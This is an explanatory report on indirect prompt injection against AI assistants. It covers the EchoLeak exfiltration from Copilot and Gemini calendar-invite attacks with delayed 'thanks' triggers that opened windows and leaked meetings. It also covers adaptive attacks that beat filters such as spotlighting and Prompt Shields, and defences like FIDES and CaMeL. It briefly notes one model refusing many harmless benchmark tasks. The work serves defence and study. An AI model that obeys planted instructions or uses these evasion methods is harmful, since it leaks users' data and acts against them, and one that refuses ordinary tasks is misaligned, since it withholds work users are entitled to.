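Aim also considered a subtler method. A language model can still interpret a text after someone replaces some letters with similar-looking digits or symbols, or adds random characters. But the embedding model, which turns text into vectors for the search, may place the altered text far from the original. An attacker could therefore make many altered copies of the same instructions, with vectors spread over the range of possible questions.

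To test the idea, Aim used OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-ada-002 and found that the cosine similarity between a text and its altered version could fall to 0.7. That score indicates little similarity in this model, which gave a higher one to "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science", phrases with hardly anything in common. The figure is a low value for one embedding model, not an average. It shows that altered copies can move away from the original, but not that they would land near questions that employees ask. Aim couldn't choose copies that did without knowing which embedding model Copilot used, and the attack used plain headings instead.

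### Scope violation

Once Copilot had retrieved a section of the email, the email's instructions directed it to put the most sensitive information in its context into the image address, so the attacker didn't have to know what there was to steal. The context could include earlier messages in the conversation, other retrieved passages, and the names of the user and her organisation. The attack could still reach less data than Rehberger's 2024 attack, whose instructions made Copilot search the mailbox for more. If an employee had asked only about parental leave, the context might have contained little worth stealing.

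Ravia regards this step as the core of the attack and calls it an "LLM scope violation". He defines this as an attacker's instructions in untrusted content making the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In his view, an email from outside an organisation should not be able to reach data inside it. He compares the email to a low-privilege program that uses a more privileged one to reach protected resources, which makes Copilot a confused deputy.

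He wants a separate name because a narrower category may allow a more precise defence. His example is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data to a part of memory than that part can hold. Once programmers had identified overflows of the stack (the memory a program uses to keep track of its running functions) as a separate kind, they could put a known value there and have the program check whether it had changed. A similar defence against EchoLeak would check whether text from outside was making the model use data from inside, rather than look for suspicious wording in the email. Aim sells a product that it says does this, so it had a commercial interest in the term.

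EchoLeak shows why permissions are not enough. Copilot read only what the employee could have opened herself, and the attacker never logged in, yet the data still leaked. An organisation could have corrected every overshared file and still lost whatever was in Copilot's context when she used it.

Ravia's rule is hard to apply, however. Suppose a supplier emails a finance manager to ask which of his invoices are unpaid, and she tells Copilot to draft a reply. The supplier's email now determines which internal data Copilot looks up, as the manager wants. Ravia's condition about explicit consent presumably allows this, but the manager agreed only to a reply. If the email also asks for next year's budget, the software has to determine whether she meant to share that too.

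Willison saw EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks that researchers had already demonstrated in other products, and he didn't think it needed its own term. He is right that the mechanism is the same, and a model alone probably can't enforce Ravia's rule. But the software around the model can record which passages came from outside and restrict what happens before and after the model runs.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) offers a definition that suits this approach better. It covers cases where untrusted content can control a system that has both access to confidential data and an unrestricted way to send data out, which closely matches Willison's lethal trifecta. A designer can remove either the access or the unrestricted way out without guessing what the user meant. The definition is also narrower than Ravia's, because it doesn't cover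 an outsider who uses internal data only to make a false answer more convincing.

### Repair and severity

Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that Microsoft took five months to deal with the flaw, which he considered very slow. This was partly because it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain such a new kind of problem to them. Microsoft tried a fix in April but found related problems in May. Aim held back its findings until Microsoft had finished. A later case study, *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), dates the complete fix to May. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim and Microsoft both disclosed the flaw on 11 June 2025.

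Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected any customers, and Aim knew of no victims either. A 14 June assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also lists no exploitation, according to the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025). Outsiders can't check Microsoft's records, so the company's assurance is the main evidence that nobody had used the attack before the fix. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, which is true only in the sense that the researchers' attack worked on a real product.

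Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or Critical, on CVSS, the standard severity scale for software vulnerabilities. EchoLeak also met the criteria for the top rating on Microsoft's own scale for AI flaws because, unlike Rehberger's chain, it needed no click.

The US National Vulnerability Database scored EchoLeak lower, at 7.5, or High. According to GCVE's record, under both ratings the attack is easy to carry out over a network, requires no account or user action, and seriously threatens confidential data. Microsoft gave a higher score because it assumed the attack could also alter some data and cause harm beyond the component with the flaw, which CVSS calls a change of scope. Neither score counts the employee's question to Copilot as user interaction, although the attack depends on such a question.

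Aim gave conflicting answers about whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator's setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack. Yet Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, a shorter page for customers, attributes the vulnerability to Copilot's default configuration. It adds that organisations could use data loss prevention tags, which mark sensitive material so that software can restrict its use, or set Copilot to ignore external emails. If the second setting worked as described, it would have stopped EchoLeak at the start. It would also have prevented Copilot from summarising emails from customers and suppliers, a serious drawback for a sales or purchasing department.

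### Proposed defences

Reddy and Gujral, of George Washington University, worked from public accounts of EchoLeak. They did not discover it and ran no experiments, so their proposals and their comparison of defences are predictions about what would have stopped it. They mention "our tests" in the text accompanying the comparison, but they label the comparison theoretical and state elsewhere that they did no testing.

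Reddy and Gujral's most promising proposal relies on provenance, the record of where a piece of text came from and who could have written it. Copilot would answer from internal sources by default and use outside emails only if the user asked for them. It would not combine outside and inside material in an answer without authorisation. Copilot would then never retrieve a stranger's email to answer a question about parental leave, and Reddy and Gujral conclude that EchoLeak would fail "by design". However, their comparison lists the same measure as failing to prevent zero-click theft. Both can be right, because the measure would block the attack that Aim demonstrated, but if a user asks Copilot to compare a supplier's email with her own files, the supplier's text enters the context with her approval.

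Reddy and Gujral also suggest putting tags around outside text and telling the model never to obey instructions inside them. Like other labels, the tags could make attacks fail more often but could not guarantee that every attack fails. Removing web addresses from outside emails before the model receives them seems more reliable, because Copilot can't copy an attacker's address that it never received into its answer. But attackers can encode text to get it past a filter, as Reddy and Gujral warn. They mention reports that Microsoft began removing footnote-style links and embedded images from outside content after EchoLeak and added options to limit Copilot's use of outside messages.

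Other proposals apply after the model has written its answer. The software could permit only a small, safe part of Markdown, remove links to unapproved sites and use a content security policy without wildcards. Reddy and Gujral expect a strict policy to stop this kind of data theft, but EchoLeak sent data out through an approved site. Shortening the list of approved sites helps only if none of the remaining sites will fetch a URL supplied by an outsider.

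A signed image proxy would deal with that problem more directly. The browser would load images only through a server that requires a cryptographic signature on each address, and Microsoft's software would sign only addresses it had approved. A hidden instruction could still make Copilot write the attacker's address, but Copilot could not produce a valid signature for it.

Reddy and Gujral also propose that the software ask the user before it contacts an outside address. In EchoLeak the browser sent its request without asking the employee. A prompt would have given her a chance to refuse, though people who see such prompts every day may approve them without reading the address.

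## 2025 and 2026: the defences vendors built and how they did in tests

In July 2025, a month after the disclosure of EchoLeak, Microsoft explained how it defends its assistants against indirect prompt injection. It uses both probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever the model writes. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences, but nobody has found a deterministic way to detect an injection, so it also relies on probabilistic ones and designs its products on the assumption that some injections will work.

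Google DeepMind had published its own account two months earlier, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports tests of the Gemini model without the further safeguards Google adds in its products, so its attack rates are probably higher than those a Gemini for Workspace user would face.

### Marking text from outside

Microsoft's spotlighting method helps a model tell the user's request from outside text. It has three modes. Delimiting puts a marker before and after the outside text. The marker is random so that an attacker can't copy it into an email and make his own words seem to fall outside the marked text. Datamarking puts a special character between the words, so the text is marked throughout. Encoding rewrites the text in a code such as Base64, which a capable model can read but looks nothing like the user's request.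 In all three modes, the system prompt includes an instruction not to obey anything in the marked text.

Spotlighting does well in static tests, which use a fixed list of attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker studies the defence and revises the attack until it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive tests on twelve published defences. Two of these mainly target jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In its automated attacks, a program proposed injections, tried them against the defence, scored the results and used the scores to write the next batch. The published attack success rates were near zero for most of the twelve defences, but the team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

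The researchers tested spotlighting on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, Slack and travel tasks in which planted text is meant to divert the assistant. AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The search did equally well against prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text. In one successful attack on sandwiching, the planted text presented the attacker's task as a step the assistant had to complete before doing what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't help much against this trick, because the attacker's task appears to serve that request.

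Unlike a stranger who emails a Copilot user, these attackers had a large computing budget and got feedback after each attempt. The stranger can't see Copilot's answers to the user, but he can practise on his own subscription if it has the same defences as the user's.

### Filters and a public contest

Microsoft trained its injection classifier, Prompt Shields, on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating it. An application that uses Prompt Shields must block whatever it flags or take some other precaution. In July 2026 Microsoft (2026) told administrators that Defender for Office 365, its email security product, would also scan incoming mail for injections. Defender quarantines the messages it rates most likely to contain injections before an assistant can read them, and the feature is on by default for customers with the Plan 2 or E5 subscription.

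The best public evidence on such filters comes from a contest that researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere ran between December 2024 and April 2025. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 participants made 461,640 submissions, 208,095 of them distinct. Each submission was an email to a simulated user whose assistant could read her mail and send messages. To win, the email had to reach the assistant, get past the defences and make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address.

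The contest had four levels. At the first, the user asked for a summary of her two latest emails, one of which was the attacker's. At the second, she asked for a summary of her ten latest. At the third, she asked about a project, so the attacker also had to write an email that the search would retrieve. At the fourth, she asked about a budget, and the attacker had to get an email retrieved again, steal a profit forecast from another email and put it in the outgoing message.

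Participants knew how each defence worked and learned which steps of an attempt had succeeded, but they couldn't see the assistant's answers. Besides spotlighting and Prompt Shields, they faced two detectors, an LLM judge and TaskTracker. The LLM judge was a language model that the organisers had prompted to decide whether an email contained an injection. TaskTracker, a Microsoft method, compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads the outside text for signs that its task has changed.

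These are the results for the fourth level, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the assistant's model:

| Defence | Teams that beat it, among those that tried |
|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 60% |
| Spotlighting | 53% |
| TaskTracker | 44% |
| LLM judge | 32% |
| All of them together | 17% |

Microsoft's commercial classifier was the easiest to beat. Microsoft has since updated it, but an updated version also missed about a third of the first phase's attacks when the organisers tested it. The organisers think the classifier is weak because it judges an email by its text alone, and ordinary work email is full of instructions. One successful submission read like a note from a harried colleague who needed a confirmation sent and promised pizza and beer in return. The LLM judge did much better but costs much more to run.

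With spotlighting on, almost no attack succeeded against the other model in the contest, Microsoft's smaller Phi-3, at the levels with many emails. The organisers suspect that the extra characters left Phi-3 unable to process the emails properly, which would also have made it a poor assistant.

Fewer than 1% of submissions in the first phase succeeded completely. Emails that persuaded the model to act were also more likely to be detected. About 19% of the emails that the defences detected got the model to call its email tool, compared with 4% of those that went undetected. The low overall success rate is weak evidence that users are safe, because most submissions were drafts and a team needed only one that worked.

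For a second phase, the organisers strengthened every detector, added defensive instructions to the prompt and blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks. After that, nobody got past all the combined defences on GPT-4o-mini. This is the best result for combined filters in any of these tests, but the phase lasted only five weeks, and the organisers made too many changes at once to know which had helped.

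### What a 99% filter lets through

When the organisers later retested the first phase's successful attacks against the LLM judge, it flagged 99.4% of them. Yet about a third of the teams that had tried to beat it at the fourth level had succeeded, which was possible because a team could try hundreds of times.

Suppose a filter has a 99% chance of blocking each attempt, regardless of what happened to the others. The chance that it blocks all of 200 attempts is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 87%. With 69 attempts, the chance that at least one passes is already about 50%. A theft is less likely than these figures, because the model must also follow the instructions in an email that passes, but they show that a high blocking rate gives little protection against a persistent attacker.

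But real attempts are unlikely to be independent, so this calculation could overstate or understate the attacker's chances. If he sends the same email 200 times and the classifier always gives the same text the same score, he has in effect made one attempt, with a 1% chance of passing. If he learns from his failures, he may need far fewer than 200 attempts.

The contest data suggest that attempts differed a lot in their chance of success. Teams that eventually beat Prompt Shields made an average of 89 submissions before their first success, with a standard deviation of 426. If every submission had had the same independent chance of success, the standard deviation would have been close to the average. Some of the spread comes from combining levels of different difficulty, and some from teams reusing attacks that had worked on earlier levels.

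Different filters also tend to miss the same attacks, so adding a second filter helps less than its own score suggests. Abdelnabi and colleagues tested four detectors on the 25,323 first-phase attacks that had made the model call its email tool. Prompt Shields missed 39.6%, two versions of TaskTracker missed 23.9% and 11.9%, and the LLM judge missed 0.6%. If their errors had been unrelated, about two attacks would have got past all four. The reported combined detection rate of 99.8% implies that about 50 did.

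Nasr and colleagues found the same weakness in four other detectors. Their search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them, including Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. After every attempt, the search received the detector's confidence score, which showed whether it was getting closer to evading detection. One successful injection looked like a company policy about deleting a temporary file whenever someone rescheduled a meeting. A detector that flagged such text would also flag many genuine emails.

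Another defence, MELON, relies on the attacker not knowing how it works. It runs the model twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise. If the model calls the same tools both times, the instruction to call them must have come from the outside text. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without information about the second run, and 95% of the time when given a description of MELON. It reached the higher rate by adding a condition that made the injected text harmless when the request was for a summary.

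In an online competition, more than 500 participants collectively beat every combination of defence and task that Nasr and colleagues selected for comparison, while the automated search beat 69% of them. The team still recommends detectors as a way to stop unsophisticated attacks that takes few resources.

### Training the model to resist

Google tried to make Gemini itself better at ignoring injected instructions. In tests by Shi and colleagues, each conversation contained invented private data, such as a passport number, and the user asked Gemini to summarise an email or calendar entry. An attack succeeded if text planted in that email or entry made Gemini send the data to the attacker or write it into a calendar event the attacker could see. The attacker had to use the same text for many conversations without knowing their contents.

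In every scenario, at least one of three automated methods found an attack text that worked against an unprotected Gemini 2.0 in more than 70% of the test conversations, for less than $10. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on thousands of successful attacks, each paired with a response that carried out the user's request and ignored the attacker's. Gemini 2.5 showed no noticeable loss of general ability, although many researchers had expected this kind of training to cause one.

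The success rate of a set of attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 fell from 92% to 18%. Google then used the attack programs to develop new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself. TAP, a method that writes its injections in ordinary language, succeeded in 54% of the email tests and 95% of the calendar tests, compared with almost 100% of both on Gemini 2.0. The training examples had included the email tool but not the calendar tool. Training worked far better against a method that builds attacks out of random-looking text, which succeeded in 4% of the email tests and none of the calendar tests. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's resistance if they had tested only the older attacks.

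Google got surprisingly good results by telling the model, in a sentence added after the retrieved text, not to reveal the user's private information. This cut TAP's success in the calendar test to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. A description of prompt injection placed before the retrieved text had helped much less, so the position seems to matter. But a work assistant can't always refuse to share private information, since a user may well want it to send her passport number to a travel agent. The researchers also suspect that the warning worked well because their test was simple, and that it would do worse against attacks with several steps.

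Results for Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, varied widely with the test. AgentDojo's benchmark attacks succeeded 2% of the time. Emails from the LLMail-Inject contest, which people had written to beat other models, succeeded 32% of the time, and an adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 96% of the time. The tasks differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the AgentDojo result alone would have greatly understated the model's vulnerability.

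Newer models resist hidden instructions better. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tried 949 fixed attacks on each of five models. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. They warn that GPT-5.5's score may reflect the benchmark's choice of attacks more than the model's resistance. Claude Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised a well-known security test, and refusing tasks makes a model harder to misuse. Only 2.1% of attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but it completed just 28% of the ordinary tasks.

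The contest emails suggest that resistance to older attacks may not carry over well to new ones. They worked on GPT-5 22.8% of the time, while attacks in older benchmarks of assistants that use tools had worked on it 0.2% of the time or less. Abdelnabi and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new injections based on techniques from the contest. Ten worked on GPT-5.2 and 90 on GPT-5.4-mini, though none were revised after failing.

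### Blocking images and links, and asking the user

Microsoft's deterministic defences include blocks on outside images and certain untrusted links, which close those routes for leaking data without having to recognise an injection. These blocks don't stop false answers or the misuse of tools, and EchoLeak got past them by relaying data through Teams.

Where Microsoft can't detect or block an attack well enough, it asks the user to confirm the action. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it herself. This works against an assistant that tries to email a stranger, because she can see the recipient and the message. Costa, Köpf and colleagues point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) that frequent approval requests cause "confirmation fatigue" and that an attacker can try to talk the user into agreeing.

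Confirmation also works only if the user can see what she is approving. She would not notice data that Copilot had written in invisible characters, as it did in Rehberger's 2024 attack. Confirmation does not help against a false answer either, such as the wrong bank details in Bargury's demonstration, because the user will approve the payment herself.

### Rules that don't rely on the model's judgement

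A stricter approach keeps outside text away from the model that decides what to do. Willison proposed this in 2023 as the "Dual LLM" pattern. One model, the planner, sees the user's request and can call tools but never reads outside text. A second, quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

Suppose the finance manager asks the assistant to summarise this week's budget messages and send the summary to Anna. The planner has the software fetch the messages and store them in a variable, a named container whose contents the planner can't see. It then has the quarantined model summarise the messages and store the summary in a second variable, and has the email tool send that summary to Anna. A hidden instruction in the supplier's email may spoil the summary, but it can't change the recipient, because the planner set the recipient before the quarantined model read the email.

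Microsoft's version is FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed. It gives every piece of data two labels that software can check, one for whether its source is trusted and one for who may read it. When the assistant combines data, the result keeps the restrictions of every piece. If one email is open to Anna and Ben and another to Ben and Carla, a summary of both is open only to Ben. If either email came from an untrusted source, the summary is untrusted too.

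Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against fixed rules. A rule might let the assistant send email only if the planner chose to do so without having seen untrusted text. This is close to the rule that David C endorsed, but it leaves the assistant more useful. FIDES keeps the supplier's email in a variable, so the assistant can summarise or forward it without the planner losing its privileges.

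Some requests can't work this way because the next step depends on what the email says. For example, the manager might ask the assistant to create a calendar entry if anyone has requested a meeting. FIDES can limit the quarantined model to answering yes or no, and show the planner only that answer. An email with false claims could still produce a false yes and put false details in the calendar entry, but a yes or no can't contain a new instruction. If the request is more open-ended, such as "do whatever Anna's email asks", the planner may have to read the email. The rules then block any important action unless Anna counts as a trusted source.

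Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After correcting the benchmark's scoring errors by hand, they counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary assistant, 21 against FIDES with its rules turned off, and none with the rules on. A static test is less of a problem here than it was for spotlighting, because the rules check where text came from, which rewording an attack doesn't change. But the rules work only as well as the labels and policies people give them. The count also left out attacks that changed what a message said without changing what the assistant did.

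The protection had a considerable cost in completed tasks, measured here without any attacks:

| AgentDojo tasks | Ordinary assistant, no rules | Ordinary assistant with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks on average than an ordinary assistant under the same rules. That is a fair way to compare designs, but the assistants people use now have no such rules. FIDES scored 16 points lower than those assistants on workspace tasks and about 46 points lower on banking and Slack tasks.

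Some of these failures were intentional, because many of the banking tasks told the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent. Others happened because GPT-4o mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, so at least some of the failures should disappear as models improve.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, takes the separation further. As Peters-Gill and colleagues describe it, the planner writes a complete Python program before the assistant reads any outside text. A special interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the security policy at every tool call. An email can affect which branch of the program runs but can't add a new one. A policy can also forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't allowed to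 read it, even if the program includes a step that sends an email.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with current models on AssetOpsBench, in which a central assistant delegates parts of a professional task to four specialised ones. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because the planner writes its program before seeing any results. Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, co-wrote the paper, but its main finding is a flaw in how CaMeL works when assistants cooperate.

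In the demonstration, a user asked a central assistant to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A database assistant fetched the records, one of which contained a planted instruction. The central assistant safely handled the records as data, but then put the summary into a written request to a messaging assistant. The messaging assistant treated the whole request, including the planted instruction, as coming from its user. It sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed it to an outsider. All three assistants were running CaMeL, and each had kept to its own plan.

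The repair resembles the parameterised queries that stop SQL injection. An assistant that delegates a task sends the instruction and the data through separate channels, and the interpreter blocks retrieved text from entering the instruction. On the researchers' multi-assistant version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL applied to each assistant separately. The repair reduced the rate to zero. It also lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 percentage points, or by less than one point for the two strongest models.

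To use either design, a company would have to decide which sources to trust and what each tool may do with data from them. Costa and colleagues suggest working out an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, but note that people may have shared it more widely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that even CaMeL's restricted form of Python makes strong guarantees difficult, and recommends a simpler language built for security. It also explains why a system should check where data came from. A sandbox, which limits what a program can reach, can allow or forbid email, but once it allows email, an injected instruction can make the assistant send confidential data in a plausible message.

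It is unclear whether either design now runs in Copilot or Gemini for Workspace. In July 2025 Microsoft listed FIDES under research for its next generation of defences, and the email protection it introduced a year later was another detector. The drop in completed workspace tasks, from 75% to 59%, may be one reason to hesitate, because users would notice it every day but would rarely know that the assistant had stopped an attack.

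## August 2025 to January 2026: calendar invitations, spreadsheets and connected mailboxes

Between August 2025 and January 2026, while vendors were still adding these defences, researchers published another group of attacks. The attacks began with a calendar invitation, a spreadsheet, a shared document or an email. One of the targets was ChatGPT, which users could by then connect to their mailboxes. All were demonstrations, and the vendors had changed their products before the researchers published the details. The assistants could do more than those of 2024. Gemini could open the windows of a flat, and ChatGPT could browse the web from OpenAI's servers.

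### An invitation that waits for "thanks"

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked three products that run on Gemini: the web app, the mobile app and Google Assistant. The attacker needs only a laptop and the victim's email address, and sends the victim a meeting invitation with instructions for Gemini in the title.

Gemini divided its work among agents, each of which handled one kind of task with its own tools. A central model, the orchestrator, dealt with the user, planned the work and called the agents for Calendar, Gmail, Google Home and other services. Google let only the orchestrator start agents, and had each agent keep its context private and return only its output. These limits did not stop the attack, because the Calendar agent's output was a list of event titles and the attacker had written one of them. The orchestrator therefore received the attacker's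 instructions as part of that output, and it could start any agent.

The event titles began with text that imitated the end of the event list, so the rest of each title seemed to come from outside the calendar. Microsoft's spotlighting uses random markers to prevent this.

A title full of instructions is easier to notice than a long description. But according to Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack*, the interface shows only five events and hides a sixth behind a "Show more" button, though Gemini still reads it. An attacker could therefore hide the malicious invitation by sending several harmless ones with it.

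The user then asked an ordinary question, such as what her next events were. In most of the demonstrations, Gemini at first only listed the events, because the instructions planted in the event title were to wait until she typed a common word such as "thanks". When she thanked Gemini for the list, it opened the windows in her home.

Johann Rehberger had demonstrated this delayed trigger against Gemini in February 2024 and again a year later, according to Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025). He later used it against Microsoft Copilot, and Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes it as a way to make an attack more reliable.

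Witts (2025), in *Google’s Gemini AI Agent Tricked By Malicious Calendar Invites*, reported from Black Hat that the delay got round Google's limits on agents starting other agents. Suppose a safeguard stops the assistant from using other tools while it is handling a stranger's text. When the user asks about her events, the assistant uses only the calendar, so the safeguard doesn't block anything. When she says "thanks", the stranger's event title is still in the context, but the newest message is her own, so opening the windows looks like a response to it.

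A defence against delayed triggers therefore has to track outside text for as long as it stays in the conversation. Labels like those in FIDES should do this, because their restrictions on data do not expire when the user sends another message. Nassi and colleagues propose a similar rule, under which an assistant that had used a tool that brought in outside data would need confirmation before starting other agents.

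Nassi and colleagues call the method a "half-click" attack. The victim has to ask about her calendar or email, but she probably does that several times a day. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a later analysis of the Zoom demonstration, adds that asking about the calendar does not guarantee that the planted text takes effect. Nassi and colleagues give no success rates, so it is hard to tell how many invitations an attacker would need.

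### From deleted events to open windows

The paper lists 14 scenarios. The ratings in the last column come from a method the researchers adapted from the car industry.

| Scenario | What the researchers showed | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive content | Google Assistant read out abuse and a false medical diagnosis | High |
| Spam | Gemini recommended a crowdfunding project and gave a link | Medium |
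| Phishing | No separate test, but the spam link could have led to a fake site | Very high |
| Disinformation | No new test, since Rehberger had already planted false entries in Gemini's memory | Low |
| Calendar changes | Gemini deleted an event chosen at random, and in another test added events | Medium |
| Windows | Gemini opened the windows of a flat | Critical |
| Boiler | Gemini switched it on | High |
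| Lights | Gemini switched them on | High |
| Download | The phone began to download a file | Medium |
| Location | The phone opened a web page, which revealed its approximate location | High |
| Video | The phone joined the attacker's Zoom meeting and sent video of the user | Critical |
| Meetings | The titles of six events leaked | Very high |
| Email | The subject line of an email leaked | Critical |
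| Worm | No test, but stolen contacts could have received the same attack | Critical |

The attacker used two invitations to steal meeting titles. Instructions in the first made Gemini add the names of the day's events to a web address and show that address as the source of its answer. Instructions in the second made Gemini open the address when the user said "thanks". Gemini opened it in the phone's browser, through an agent that can launch other apps on Android, and the attacker's server recorded the six titles. Earlier attackers had to find a way to make the browser load an image or persuade the user to click a link, but in this attack Gemini opened the link itself.

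The download, the location test and the Zoom call all relied on the same agent, so these attacks did not work on an iPhone. Nassi and colleagues call this lateral movement on the device, because the attack passes from Gemini to apps with permissions Gemini lacks. For example, Gemini could open a meeting link in Zoom, which already had access to the camera.

The email test achieved less than its rating suggests. A subject line can reveal a lot, but the paper doesn't describe Gemini leaking the body of a message. The researchers extrapolated the worm from this test and did not build one. It would have to collect contacts from the victim's email and send each of them a new attack.

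The study covers 14 scenarios, the number given in both the paper and Wired. DEF CON's *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), the abstract of a conference talk by the same researchers, mentions 15 exploitations, probably because the paper's results table has 15 rows. The table lists the Zoom attack twice, once for an invitation and once for an email. The paper reports separate experiments for 11 of the scenarios, but not for phishing, disinformation or the worm.

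### How the researchers rated the risk

The paper's most quoted result is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk. This figure seems to come from the same double count, since 11 of the 15 rows is 73%, whereas 10 of the 14 scenarios is 71%. The difference is trivial and matters less than what the ratings mean.

Each scenario gets an impact rating and a likelihood rating, and a grid combines the two. The impact rating reflects the worst of the scenario's financial, operational, safety and privacy harms. Opening the windows is easy to reverse and costs almost nothing, but someone could photograph the resident through them, so the scenario is rated critical for privacy.

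Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, with higher scores for attacks that are easier to carry out. These are the scores for a typical attack in the study, following the paper's description:

| Factor | What the attack needs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop | 3 |
| Expertise | The skills of a computing graduate | 2 |
| Opportunity | Any time | 3 |
| Knowledge | The victim's email address | 2 |
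| Preparation | Less than a day | 3 |
| User's part | A question she asks often | 2 |

The scores add up to 15, so the average is 2.5. An average of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". Phishing scores lower because the user has to type in her details.

The label "likely" is misleading because none of the six factors measures how many people attempt such attacks or how often Gemini follows the planted text. An average of 2.5 means the attack is easy to try. The result is fairly solid when read that way. Taking a point off any one factor would lower the average to 2.33, which is still "likely", and the same ten scenarios would still rate high or worse.

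Nassi and colleagues then rated the scenarios again, assuming Google had adopted a set of defences. These included confirmation before an agent uses a second tool, stricter separation between agents, and simple filters for suspicious input and output. The assistant would also compare what it does with and without the outside text, and check with the user if the two differed. The researchers also assumed that an attacker would then need AI expertise, a cluster of graphics processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. The average fell to 1.17, or "unlikely", and no scenario rated above medium.

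This second result is much weaker. The boundary for "unlikely" is 1.2, so one more point on any factor would raise the average to 1.33 and return the worst scenarios to high risk. The assumptions about the attacker also look optimistic, because people in the LLMail-Inject contest beat several filters at once with emails they wrote by hand. Confirmation doesn't have this weakness, since an attacker can't use more computing power to click the button for the user.

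### Google's changes

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to deal with them. Google says it deployed its defences to all users before the researchers presented the work that August. It added confirmations for risky operations, including those that involve Workspace data, several apps or home devices. It also improved its checks on web addresses and its classifier for injected instructions, then reran the researchers' prompts with many variations.

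The confirmations address the attacks on the home most directly. A user who says "thanks" and is then asked to confirm opening her windows will probably refuse. Andy Wen, who manages security for Google Workspace, told Wired that "there's just certain things that should not be fully automated". The classifier is less certain to stop an attack. Bruce Schneier, discussing the study in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (Schneier on Security, 2025), wrote that there is no way to block such attacks "as a class".

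Google had been much less concerned in 2024, when it declined to fix the false summaries that Martin and Yeung reported. The planted text in the new study was no more sophisticated, but Gemini could now use tools to act on it.

Google's statement called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on working accounts. Perhaps Google meant that no criminal had used them. Wen told Wired that none had, and that real-world prompt injection attacks were "exceedingly rare", but outsiders cannot check Google's records on this.

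Wen also argued that the researchers had changed the default settings for who can add invitations to a user's calendar. A user can accept invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after responding to them by email. The researchers replied that some of the attacks also worked through the subject of an email or the title of a document. That is a good answer for those attacks, which included the Zoom call and the email leak. But the paper describes the attacks on the home only with invitations, and stricter settings might have made those harder for a stranger. A colleague or former partner would still count as a known sender, and Nassi and colleagues name people like these among the possible attackers.

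### Private meetings in a new calendar event

In January 2026 the security company Miggo published an attack that used the calendar both to deliver the instructions and to get the data out. According to Malwarebytes' *Malicious Google Calendar invites could expose private data* (2026), the attacker invites the victim to an event and puts instructions in its description. When the victim asks Gemini about her schedule, it reads her events, including the attacker's, and follows the instructions. It summarises her private meetings, creates a new event and writes the summary into that event's description.

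According to Çıtak (2026), in *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites*, the attacker could see the new event in many companies' set-ups, so he only had to open his calendar to read the summary. He might not have been able to see it where a company shares calendars more strictly.

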